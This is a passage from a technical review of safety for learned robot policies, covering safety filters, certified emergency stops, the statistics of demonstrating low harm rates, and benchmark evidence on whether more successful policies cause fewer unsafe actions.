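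In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) address several of these failures. Their filter uses a three-dimensional map of occupied space, so nobody has to name the obstacle first, and it covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. On SafeLIBERO, it raised π0.5's collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% and also increased task success. They also ran it on a real arm while people and moving objects got in the way. Their guarantee holds only if the map never underestimates the obstacles. The collision figures here all count contacts with objects, so they cannot show how many would have broken something or hurt someone.

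*SafeDojo* offers a rare comparison of training and filtering, because every method started from the same policy, already trained on collision-free demonstrations. The baselines included AEGIS and SafeVLA. When obstacles were near the target, as in its training, SafeDojo's method completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest baseline. When obstacles were farther away but in the robot's path, which the method had not trained on, the paper claims only that it was competitive with the strongest baseline that did not use a world model. This is consistent with the filter advocates' worry about unfamiliar situations, but it does not show that the filter handled them better.

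### Certified stops and monitors

Factories have long relied on a simpler kind of layer. To certify an emergency stop, an engineer has to show that a separate, much smaller system will detect a dangerous condition and bring the robot to a safe state, even when components fail. She does not have to prove that the robot's main controller never makes a mistake. A stop with a handful of possible states can be analysed exhaustively, unlike a policy with billions of parameters. IEC 61508, the main general standard for this field, known as functional safety, grades safety functions on a four-level scale by dependability.

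Nvidia applied this reasoning to robots controlled by learned models when it launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026. Nvidia says the system's computer includes a "safety island", a section with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. The island can still send a stop signal if the main processors fail. Nvidia rates its hardware as capable of the third of the four safety levels in IEC 61508.

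In one application, cameras mounted around a warehouse track people and vehicles, while a monitor checks whether the images are reliable enough to use. If the lights dim or steam covers a lens, the monitor reports that conditions no longer resemble the training data, and the system falls back to a safe state. Simple fixed logic on the safety island then stops the robot or changes its speed. It can also switch off a forklift's own safety system inside a trailer when the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, and switch it back on when a worker enters. This improves efficiency but leaves anyone the cameras miss with less protection.

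Certifying a robot's parts does not show that the whole robot is safe. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the platform's readiness for functional safety certification, although its core software was already certified for cars. Nvidia's accredited laboratory can inspect how a robot maker has used the platform, but an outside agency must then certify the finished system. Traditional functional safety also deals mainly with breakdowns and design errors, but a vision model can misclassify a crouching worker even when every component works as designed. Standards for that problem are still new.

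Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, was the first company to adopt parts of Halos. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said that "safety has to be built into the robot and validated across the entire system", according to Humanoid Guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*. In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without a cage. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the robot uses AI and several sensors to detect people, while a separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. Customers will not get early access until 2027, so there is no operating record yet to support these design claims.

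### Objections from the advocates of scale

Advocates of scale can point to AEGIS's remaining collisions as evidence that perception limits how well a filter works. Depth cameras often miss clear glass, for instance, and a filter cannot keep a robot away from a wine glass that is missing from its map. *SafeDojo*, which favours training, adds that barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration that are impractical in open-ended settings. If better perception comes from more data and larger models, the filter depends on scale too.

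Defenders of filters can accept much of this. A filter has an easier task than the policy, because it only has to locate free space and can treat anything uncertain as an obstacle. It can use different sensors from the policy, and a monitor like the one in Halos can slow the robot when the images become unreliable. A distance rule also partly answers Brett Adcock's complaint that nobody can foresee every state of a humanoid, because the rule also applies in unforeseen states. These precautions reduce productivity, because a filter that avoids every doubtful object will sometimes stop the robot from reaching the one it needs for its task.

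A second objection is that geometry does not capture every hazard. A distance rule treats a mug of boiling water like an empty one and does not stop a robot from pouring bleach into the wrong bottle. Some researchers have tried to fill this gap. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Brunke and colleagues have used barrier functions to enforce limits that depend on what objects are. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) cites a VLA that takes thermal images, which could in principle reveal a hot pan. But a filter can apply a special rule to bleach only after some part of the system has recognised the bleach. Broad pretraining probably does improve that kind of recognition, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that learned methods can enforce limits that nobody can write down as a formula. On this point, the advocates of scale and of explicit training have the stronger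 argument.

Stopping is a safe response for an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot that cuts its motors can fall on someone. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres up, a fall releases roughly 1,100 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost 12 metres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described a system that chooses among countermeasures based on the kind of human presence it detects. Digit can move aside, stand still or, if someone comes very close, fold its legs and sit. Sitting removes most of the height from which it could fall, but it takes time and requires working balance control, so the safety case has to cover both of these as well as the stop switch. The international standard for such robots,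 ISO 25785-1, was still in committee review.

Another criticism is that a safety layer acts too late. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit wants robots to learn continuously from unexpected situations and failures. On this view, a robot that must rely on collision avoidance has already gone wrong earlier in its decision-making. That is a good reason to improve the policy, but even an improved policy can still fail, so the robot still needs a safety layer.

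### Scale for competence, a layer for limits

Many engineers would combine the approaches, and several robot makers already do. They use data and model size to make the policy competent, then add a separate layer to enforce the limits it must never cross. 1X's soft covering and Skild's force limits serve a similar purpose, although neither filters actions. Explicit safety training can complement both by teaching the policy about hazards that a distance rule misses.

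A better policy and a safety layer can strengthen each other. Suppose a policy begins a dangerous motion once in 1,000 tasks and the layer misses one such motion in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous motion gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If scale made the policy begin dangerous motions a tenth as often, that would fall to once in a million. A better policy also triggers the layer less often, and one with broader experience should cope better when the layer pushes it into an unusual situation. π0.5 struggled in such situations.

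The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the policy and the layer fail independently. If glare blinds the cameras that both use, the layer will miss the unsafe motions it is meant to catch, and the combined rate could stay close to once in 1,000. Two systems trained on similar images may also fail in the same situations. Combining the policy with a layer also makes it harder to tell how much scale has contributed to safety. If a fleet has fewer accidents after a new model generation, the policy may have become safer, or the layer may have caught more of its mistakes. A company can tell which happened only if it records both the policy's commands and the robot's actual motions.

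Most of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. **Do success and harm move together?** If policies that finish more tasks also cause fewer unsafe actions per task, ordinary training improves safety as a side effect. FLaRe's result on the longest task is an early warning that they may not.
2. **Can a policy learn caution from safe demonstrations alone?** If it has to experience collisions or near misses, adding more hours of flawless work will not be enough.
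3. **How quickly do collisions become rarer as data and models grow, with the training method held fixed, and do they level off above zero?** A steep decline would support relying on scale for much of the improvement, while a floor would leave a permanent job for the layer.
4. **Does a model that recognises a hazard also move differently near it?** The hope that web pretraining will make robots careful depends on this.
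5. **How often do the policy and the safety layer fail for the same reason?** The protection that a layer adds depends on the answer, and a test of either part alone cannot provide it.
6. **Can anyone demonstrate a very low injury rate by running robots and counting injuries?** If that takes more operation than companies can afford, the case for safety has to rest partly on components that engineers can analyse, however good the policy becomes.

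## How much robot operation it takes to show a lower rate of harm

We can partly answer the last of these questions with arithmetic, before running any robots. The examples below assume that a household robot damages something on average once in 10,000 hours of work, a rate chosen only for its round numbers. A hundred such robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would work 200,000 hours and cause about 20 harms a year, though chance alone could put the count in any given year well above or below 20.

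### Rare events and the rule of three

If harms happen independently of one another at a constant average rate $r$ per hour, the number $U$ in $T$ hours follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(U=k) = \frac{(rT)^k\,e^{-rT}}{k!}$$

The expected count is $rT$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{rT}$. If a fleet is expected to cause 20 harms a year, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the fleet will record between 16 and 24 in roughly two years out of three. A company could therefore truthfully report a one-third drop in harms, from 24 to 16, even if its robots had not changed.

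A count of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. The probability of no harms in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$e^{-rT} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If no event occurs in $n$ units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A company therefore needs 30,000 hours without a harm to show that its robots cause less than one per 10,000 hours. The fleet of 100 would take about eight weeks to reach that total. In the phone-charger experiment described earlier, the policy with the largest backbone triggered no safety stops in 25 attempts, but its true rate could still have been about 11% per attempt.

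The robot has a good chance of passing the eight-week test only if its true rate of harm is far below the limit the company wants to show. If its true rate were half that limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without a harm. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be one harm in about 134,000 hours, roughly one-thirteenth of the limit. The company could instead plan a test that allows one harm, but it would take about 47,000 hours.

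### Driving to safety

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns cars. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least that safe. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

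Since real cars will eventually kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count, so an estimate to within 20% takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it must drive 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing it (the study's power) and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If it is only 5% safer, 80% power takes 215 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of their study.

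How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the fleet and the severity of the event. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra notes that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already exposed the public to the risk it is trying to measure. Less severe events take much less driving to measure. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without a failure, and showing the same for reported crashes would take 1.6 million. A robot company could likewise measure its rate of minor damage, such as scuffed cupboards, long before its rate of injuries, such as crushed fingers.

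### Comparing a new model with the old one

Kalra and Paddock compared self-driving cars with a human death rate that they treated as known exactly. They acknowledge that this assumption is generous and that comparing two uncertain rates would take even more miles. A robot company that wants to know whether its new model is safer than its old one has to make that harder comparison.

Suppose the company runs both models for the same number of hours and pools the harms. If the models are equally unsafe, each harm is as likely to come from one as from the other, like a coin toss. If the new model has half the old one's rate, it causes a third of the harms. The company therefore needs enough harms to tell a coin that lands heads a third of the time from a fair one. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would also detect a new model that was worse, the total is approximately

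$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}+0.84\sqrt{\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}}{\tfrac12-\tfrac13}\right)^2 \approx 68$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The total, rounded up to 69 harms, divides into about 46 for the old model and 23 for the new. At one harm per 10,000 hours, the old model takes 460,000 hours to cause 46 harms, and the new model has to run for just as long. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger improvements, using an exact test for the largest because the approximation is poor when there are so few harms.

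| True fall in the harm rate | Expected harms, old and new | Hours for each model | Years for each model, 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 350 and 280 | 3.5 million | 17.5 |
| 50% | 46 and 23 | 460,000 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 11 and 1 | 110,000 | 0.55 |

To detect a halved rate, the fleet of 100 needs 4.6 years in total, whether it runs the models one after the other or splits the robots between them. Generalist's GEN-0 and GEN-1 came out five months apart. At that pace, a company would release about 11 more models before it finished comparing the first two. If it ran each model on the whole fleet for only five months, the old one would cause about eight harms, and the difference would be statistically significant only if the new one caused at most one. A company can therefore confirm a very large drop in the rate of harm between releases, but not a halving. For an injury that happens once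 in a million hours, every exposure in the table is a hundred times larger, and showing a halved rate takes 230 years of fleet operation per model.

Measuring success takes much less robot time than measuring harm. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with the same power and significance level. At two minutes a trial, that is about 12 hours of robot time. This difference largely explains why companies publish so many success rates and so few harm rates, but they should still count harms.

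### When the formula is too optimistic

These figures all depend on harms being independent, but in practice harms tend to cluster. If a badly placed shelf catches a robot's arm three times before somebody moves it, the log contains three harms with one cause. If harms always came in threes, the variance of the count would be three times its mean, and the company would need three times the exposure, about 1.4 million hours per model. A hundred robots in one warehouse also share the same lighting, floor and staff, so they provide less evidence than a hundred robots in separate buildings. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about ordinary robot trials, which often share a set-up or an operator, or follow one another in continuous operation.

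More hours of operation won't make a comparison between models reliable if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose every model causes 2 harms per 10,000 hours in kitchens and 0.5 in laundries. A fleet that divides its time equally between the two has an overall rate of 1.25. If the company then finds more laundry customers and the kitchen share falls to a fifth, the overall rate drops 36%, to 0.8, even though the robot in any given kitchen is exactly as dangerous as before. To tell whether a newer model is safer, the company has to compare the models on the same mix of tasks.

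Software updates raise a similar problem. A company that updates its policy every month will go through about 28 versions while collecting 460,000 hours of operation. It can combine the harm counts from those versions only by assuming that they are all equally safe, which is roughly what it wants to find out. Continual retraining on data from deployed robots may well make them safer, but it also means that no single version runs long enough to measure its rate of harm.

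People also have to notice and report harms. Kalra and Paddock put reported crashes at 190 per 100 million miles and the likely true figure at 382, so about half went unreported. If half the harms go unrecorded under both robot models, the comparison is still fair but takes twice as long. If the reporting rate differs between models, the comparison is misleading. As a policy becomes more reliable, the company will probably assign fewer people to watch each robot, and they will miss more harms, such as a chipped plate. If the share of harms recorded fell from 90% to 45%, the harm rate would appear to halve even if the true rate stayed the same.

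Finally, a company that checks its results every few months, then stops counting and announces success the first time they look significant, will be wrong too often. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard fixed-size test exceeded its nominal error rate when applied repeatedly to simulated robot policy results as they came in. Adding trials to an inconclusive experiment and testing again causes the same problem.

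### Getting by with fewer hours

Sequential tests and simulations corrected with real trials have typically cut the number of real trials robot researchers need by roughly a quarter. Counting near misses and staging hazards could cut the amount of operation needed a hundredfold or more, which is closer to what rare harms require, but these methods rely on assumptions that are harder to check.

**Sequential tests** let an evaluator look at the results after every trial without inflating the error rate. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

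$$1 + \xi\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

where the two $s$ are the policies' scores, each between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1 that they fix before seeing the result. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as it does. In comparisons on real robots with a budget of 500 trials, sequential tests of this family saved 16% to 25% of the trials when the score was simple success or failure. With partial credit for finishing part of a task, the saving was about 45%.

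These tests still need events to reach a decision. If a harmless trial scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, the evidence changes only when one policy causes harm and the other does not. Each such event can at most double the evidence, so even a perfect new policy cannot reach 20 until the old one has caused five harms, which takes about 50,000 hours at the assumed rate. The earlier test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues was designed for small experiments and needed up to 32% fewer trials than rival sequential methods. On a simulated cube-stacking task, where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time, it reached a decision after 225 attempts with each, enough for about seven successes. Both tests also require independent trials under unchanging conditions, so they solve the stopping problem but not the problems of clusters and changing tasks.

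An evaluator could get more information from each hour of operation by recording how hard the robot presses on things, not only whether something broke. Every contact would then affect the average force, but a policy could lower that average by bumping into furniture more gently while crushing fingers as often as before.

**Near misses** are events that could have become harms, and they are much more common than harms. When the RAND report came out, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a system-safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop pointed out that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He read RAND's graph as showing that a demonstration based on crashes would take about a million miles.

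The reasoning depends on how the two rates are related:

$$r_{\text{harm}} = r_{\text{near miss}} \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{near miss})$$

If near misses are 100 times as common as harms, observing 46 of them takes 4,600 hours instead of 460,000, and the fleet of 100 could finish testing each model in just over a week. But near misses can stand in for harm only if the chance that each one injures someone stays the same from one model to the next. Bishop had reason to expect that for cars, because a car keeps its airbags whatever software drives it. A robot policy controls the speed and direction of the arm, so a new version can change both the number of near misses and the chance that each causes an injury. If it halves the near misses but moves faster, and each is then twice as likely to injure someone, the injury rate stays the same. The evaluator should therefore record speed and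 force at each near miss, and define a near miss before the count begins, for example as "the gripper came within 5 centimetres of a hand at more than 250 millimetres per second". Otherwise a policy that works close to people could look worse than one that had fewer people around it.

**Staged hazards** save exposure by making dangerous situations common in the test. Ordinary testing finds fewer failures as a policy improves, a problem that He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, call the curse of rarity. They train a small model to predict which starting conditions or disturbances are likely to make the policy fail, then collect more data under those conditions. Their main purpose is to train better policies, and they count failed tasks instead of harm. But the method they use to correct for the unusual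 mix of scenes, importance sampling, also works for measuring a rate. If a scene $s$ occurs with probability $P(s)$ in normal use and $q(s)$ in the test, each result from it gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{q(s)}$$

Suppose a hand comes near the gripper in one task out of 1,000, and the robot hits it in 1% of those tasks and never causes harm otherwise. In normal use, the robot would cause 46 harms in about 4.6 million tasks. If testers put a dummy hand near the gripper in half of their tasks, they would see 46 collisions in about 9,200 tasks. They then weight each collision by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the weighted average over all the test tasks recovers the true rate of one harm per 100,000 tasks.

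This reduces the testing needed 500-fold, but the testers have to know how often hands come near the gripper, and the dummy has to be as easy to hit as a real hand, which a motionless one may not be. They also have to identify correctly where harm is likely. An ordinary task in this test has a weight of about 2, so a single harm there would raise the estimate from 1 to about 23 per 100,000 tasks. If the test leaves out some kind of scene, weighting cannot correct for the omission. He and colleagues guard against this by giving every candidate scene some chance of selection, although they warn that the weights can still become large.

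*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification, the search for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure. A team that finds ten ways to make a robot hit a dummy has ten problems to fix, but it can't tell from them how often any of those failures would happen in someone's home.

**Simulation** offers almost unlimited exposure, if the simulator is right about what matters. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct it with a small number of real trials. They run $n$ trials both on a real robot and in a matching simulated scene, and use the average gap between real score $Y$ and simulated score $f$ to adjust the result of $N$ further simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate is

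$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The tests of this method covered picking up and placing household objects, mostly toy kitchen items, in 60 paired trials. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%, and at 0.59 by more than 20%. With a slightly different set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved no real trials. More simulation helps up to a point. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that 200 random simulated starts gave much narrower intervals, and a steadier correlation with real success, than the few starts that could be matched on the robot.

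Both studies measured how well the robots did their tasks. Harm is more difficult to simulate because it often depends on exactly how hard two surfaces meet, and Badithela and colleagues list contact physics and friction among the things simulators get wrong. The correction doesn't solve this for rare events. Suppose the simulator predicts one harm in 10,000 attempts, and none occurs in 60 real trials or the matching simulated trials. The correction is then zero, but by the rule of three the real rate could still be as high as 5%, or 500 times the prediction. Ruling that out takes about as many real attempts as it would without a simulator. For rare harms, simulation is probably more useful for finding dangerous scenes that testers can stage with a real robot and a dummy hand.

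## Whether policies that succeed more often do less harm

Comparing harm rates takes much more robot time than comparing success rates, so companies could do much less testing if success rates reliably predicted harm rates. Advocates of scale have some reason to expect that they do, because the wrong motions that cause accidents often make tasks fail too.

### Four outcomes

An attempt at a task succeeds or fails, and either way it may or may not include an unsafe action. A robot that puts a cup in the sink after knocking a glass off the counter has succeeded unsafely. One that freezes with its arm in the air has failed safely. The share of tasks in which the robot does harm is therefore

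$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{success})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{success}) + P(\text{failure})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{failure})$$

Suppose 1% of successes and 10% of failures involve harm. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time does harm in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% of tasks. If its success rate rises to 90%, harm falls to 1.9% of tasks. But if the better policy also attempts three times as many tasks an hour, harm per hour rises by 24%, because 3 × 1.9 = 5.7, compared with 4.6 before. Generalist claims a speed-up of about that size for GEN-1.

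Success reduces harm in this example because failures are ten times as likely as successes to cause it. If the two were equally likely to cause harm, a higher success rate would not make the policy safer. Even a policy that always succeeded would still cause harm in 1% of its attempts. The example also assumes that both percentages stay fixed as the policy improves, but a new policy may handle objects more gently in every attempt, or begin to succeed at tasks that are inherently riskier. On the longest tasks, for example, FLaRe's success and safety cost rose together.

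### What final-state scoring misses

BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities, supplied 50 tasks for a 2025 competition. The benchmark scores an attempt by the share of sub-goals met at the end, such as "the mixer is in the cabinet". Rasouli, Wu and colleagues object in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) that a robot gets full credit for the mixer even if the robot dropped it on the way. The robot also loses no credit for knocking a chopping board onto the floor, because the goals don't mention the board.

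They propose two stricter versions of the benchmark's score, $Q$:

$$Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \qquad sQ=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i \qquad seQ=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,p_i\,h_i+\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_j}{N+M}$$

Each term is 1 or 0. For each of the $N$ sub-goals, $g_i$ is 1 if the robot met it, $p_i$ is 1 if objects such as mugs and kettles ended up within 30 degrees of upright, and $h_i$ is 1 if the robot never dropped or mishandled a critical object. For each of the $M$ supporting objects, such as a table or chopping board, $s_j$ is 1 if the object did not fall or move more than 10 centimetres. Merely touching something is not a violation. If a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops one on the way and leaves the door open, $Q$ is 3/4 and $sQ$ is 2/4.

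Rasouli and colleagues reran the competition's two best policies, RLC and Comet, on 20 of the tasks.

| Average over 20 tasks | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals met ($Q$) | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| Sub-goals met safely ($sQ$) | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| Violations per attempt, target objects | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Violations per attempt, other objects | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The raw counts of violations are more useful than either $sQ$ or $seQ$. The small drop from $Q$ to $sQ$ doesn't show that harm is rare, because $sQ$ can only take away credit for sub-goals that the robot met. On the cabbage-cooking task, RLC averaged 1.7 violations per attempt but met no sub-goals, so there was no credit to take away. $seQ$ gives credit for every supporting object left in place, so a robot that did nothing would score above zero.

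By those counts, RLC was no safer than Comet, though it met a third more sub-goals. Both committed about 0.9 violations per attempt. That tie depends on one task, cooking bacon, on which Comet averaged 4.8 violations and RLC 0.3. Without that task, RLC looks less safe than Comet, averaging about 0.91 violations per attempt to Comet's 0.68.

Two policies built on the same base model, π0.5, are too few to establish a trend, and the simulator's results are not very repeatable. When the researchers reran RLC, its scores on three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. But the study suggests why success and harm might rise together. Many attempts stalled because the robot could not grasp an object or get into position, which left it few chances to break anything. A better policy gets further into the task and so has more chances to drop objects.

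### How harmful successes and failures are

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the SafeVLA training method, provides enough data to estimate the terms in the formula. It keeps the tasks in two simulated benchmarks unchanged and checks each attempt against safety limits. Depending on the task, an attempt was unsafe if a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an uninvolved object moved more than 5 millimetres, a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees, or the arm hit itself. In 18,000 attempts, 58% of failures and 22% of successes were unsafe. Failures were more often unsafe, which the argument for scale depends on, but successes were so much more common that they made up about two-thirds of the unsafe attempts.

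The tabletop tasks come from the LIBERO benchmark. On these tasks, OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 69.4% of attempts and was unsafe in 22.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, its successor of the same size, succeeded in 97.8% and was unsafe in 19.9%. The success rate rose by 28 percentage points, but the rate of unsafe attempts fell by less than three.

If OpenVLA-OFT's successes and failures had each been unsafe as often as OpenVLA's, the unsafe share of attempts would have fallen to about 16%. Instead, the unsafe share of successes rose from 15.6% to 18.5%. The mix of tasks probably explains much of this, because OpenVLA-OFT succeeded more often at the longest tasks, where success is most likely to involve a violation. It completed 96% of them, compared with 41% for OpenVLA, and about 30% of its successes on them were unsafe.

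In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, policies that succeeded more often were not visibly safer. Among five policies that started from the same positions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe attempts stayed between 49% and 52%. For the least successful of the five, 46% of successes and 49% of failures were unsafe, so turning failures into successes could hardly make it safer. The most successful, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings but ranked sixth of the nine kitchen policies for safety.

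These percentages depend heavily on the limits. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons would increase the average share of safe kitchen attempts from 49% to 77%. In one task, moving something from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit, which may reflect the task or the limit more than the policies. The simulator smooths out brief impacts, so its peak forces are only approximate. The scenes contain no people, so "unsafe" here means a hard push or a displaced object.

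In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a much closer link between success and safety. They built 66 simulated scenarios around hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps, then sorted each attempt into one of the four outcomes.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
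| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

ACT, the weakest policy, succeeded in 32% of attempts and was unsafe in 49%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48% and was unsafe in 21%. Its higher success rate accounts for only about 3 points of the 28-point difference in unsafe attempts. If OpenVLA-OFT's successes and failures had each been unsafe as often as ACT's, it would still have been unsafe in about 46% of attempts. The other 25 points came from safer behavior in both successes and failures. Among successes, 12.5% were unsafe for OpenVLA-OFT and 37.5% for ACT. Among failures, the shares were 29% and 54%.

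Lyu and colleagues conclude that weak policies fail more dangerously than strong ones, and that safety depends partly on good perception and control. This supports the advocates of scale, as does LIBERO-Safety, another simulated benchmark in which success and collision avoidance improved together. But the four policies differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show whether data or model size caused the improvement. Gains in competence may also prevent much more harm while policies are still clumsy than once they succeed most of the time. The kitchen results don't fit this well, however, because safety there stayed flat even as success rose from 43%.

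### Hazards placed in the robot's way

The most striking evidence against the link comes from *RedVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on SafeVLA. *RedVLA* uses red teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make a system misbehave. It takes ordinary LIBERO tasks and adds one hazard to each, such as a knife lying across the bowl the robot has to pick up, or a wine bottle beside its path.

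To choose where to put the hazard, the researchers recorded where the gripper travelled, grasped and jittered in runs without it. Annotators then adjusted the hazard's position until a test policy committed the intended violation, and checked that the task was still possible. For each policy under evaluation, a program ran the task and, if no violation occurred, moved the hazard up to a centimetre towards the gripper's path. It could do this up to ten times. The instructions were always harmless.

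Of the six policies, those that did better on ordinary tasks generally committed more violations. OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary attempts, and the search elicited the intended violation in 64.9% of attempts with a hazard. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 97.1% and 90.5%. π0.5 completed the most tasks with a hazard present and had the highest rate of elicited violations, at 95.5%. It both finished the task and committed the violation in 63.6% of attempts, compared with 36.1% for OpenVLA. Very few of the violations came from robots whose actions had become unrelated to the task.

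Zhang and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and safety, but several details of the experiment weaken that reading.

The averages give equal weight to ten groups of scenarios, although the groups differ greatly in size. Most of the gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT comes from four groups, with only 14 of the 135 scenarios, in which the robot has to do two things in order, such as lighting a stove and then setting a book on it. OpenVLA committed the violation in 23% to 28% of attempts in those groups, and OpenVLA-OFT in 73% to 97%. When a single action was enough to cause the violation, such as grabbing a knife or toppling a bottle, both committed it in about 95% of attempts. If every scenario counted equally, the overall rates would be about 87% for OpenVLA and 93% for OpenVLA-OFT, a gap of 7 points instead of 26.

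A weak policy may also never reach the hazard. For example, a robot that cannot turn on the stove will not set fire to the book. OpenVLA completed only 53.7% of the long tasks these scenarios come from, even with no hazard present, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weak policies are harder to provoke because they do little purposeful work. Weakness may not be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA's violation rate in the two-step scenarios was only about half its normal success rate on those tasks. The hazard may have distracted the policy, or the policy may have avoided some hazards it could reach.

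The search also gave each policy repeated chances to go wrong. When the researchers ran each policy again in the scenes the search had produced for it, a single attempt led to the violation 45.9% of the time for OpenVLA, 70.5% for OpenVLA-OFT and 59.3% for π0.5. OpenVLA still did best, but OpenVLA-OFT now did worst instead of π0.5. A well-placed bottle probably causes a violation more often when a policy follows nearly the same path every time than when its path varies.

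The comparison also cannot show the effect of model size, because both versions of OpenVLA have 7 billion parameters. The newer one had a second camera and readings of the robot's own position, and it produced actions in chunks of eight instead of one at a time. Any of these changes could affect both how often it finishes a task and how it behaves near a knife.

In scenes without an added hazard, by contrast, violations rose as success fell. One policy, apparently π0, succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary attempts and committed violations in 0.5%. When the researchers gave it garbled, reversed, unrelated or empty instructions, average success fell to 44% and violations rose to 5%. Lower competence came with a tenfold rise in violations in this case, though a confused policy is not the same as a less well-trained one.

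The experiment shows that a policy can be good at its task but bad at noticing that a knife is lying on the bowl, a gap in competence that the ordinary success rate doesn't reveal. Better aim can even make things worse if the policy is aiming at the wrong object.

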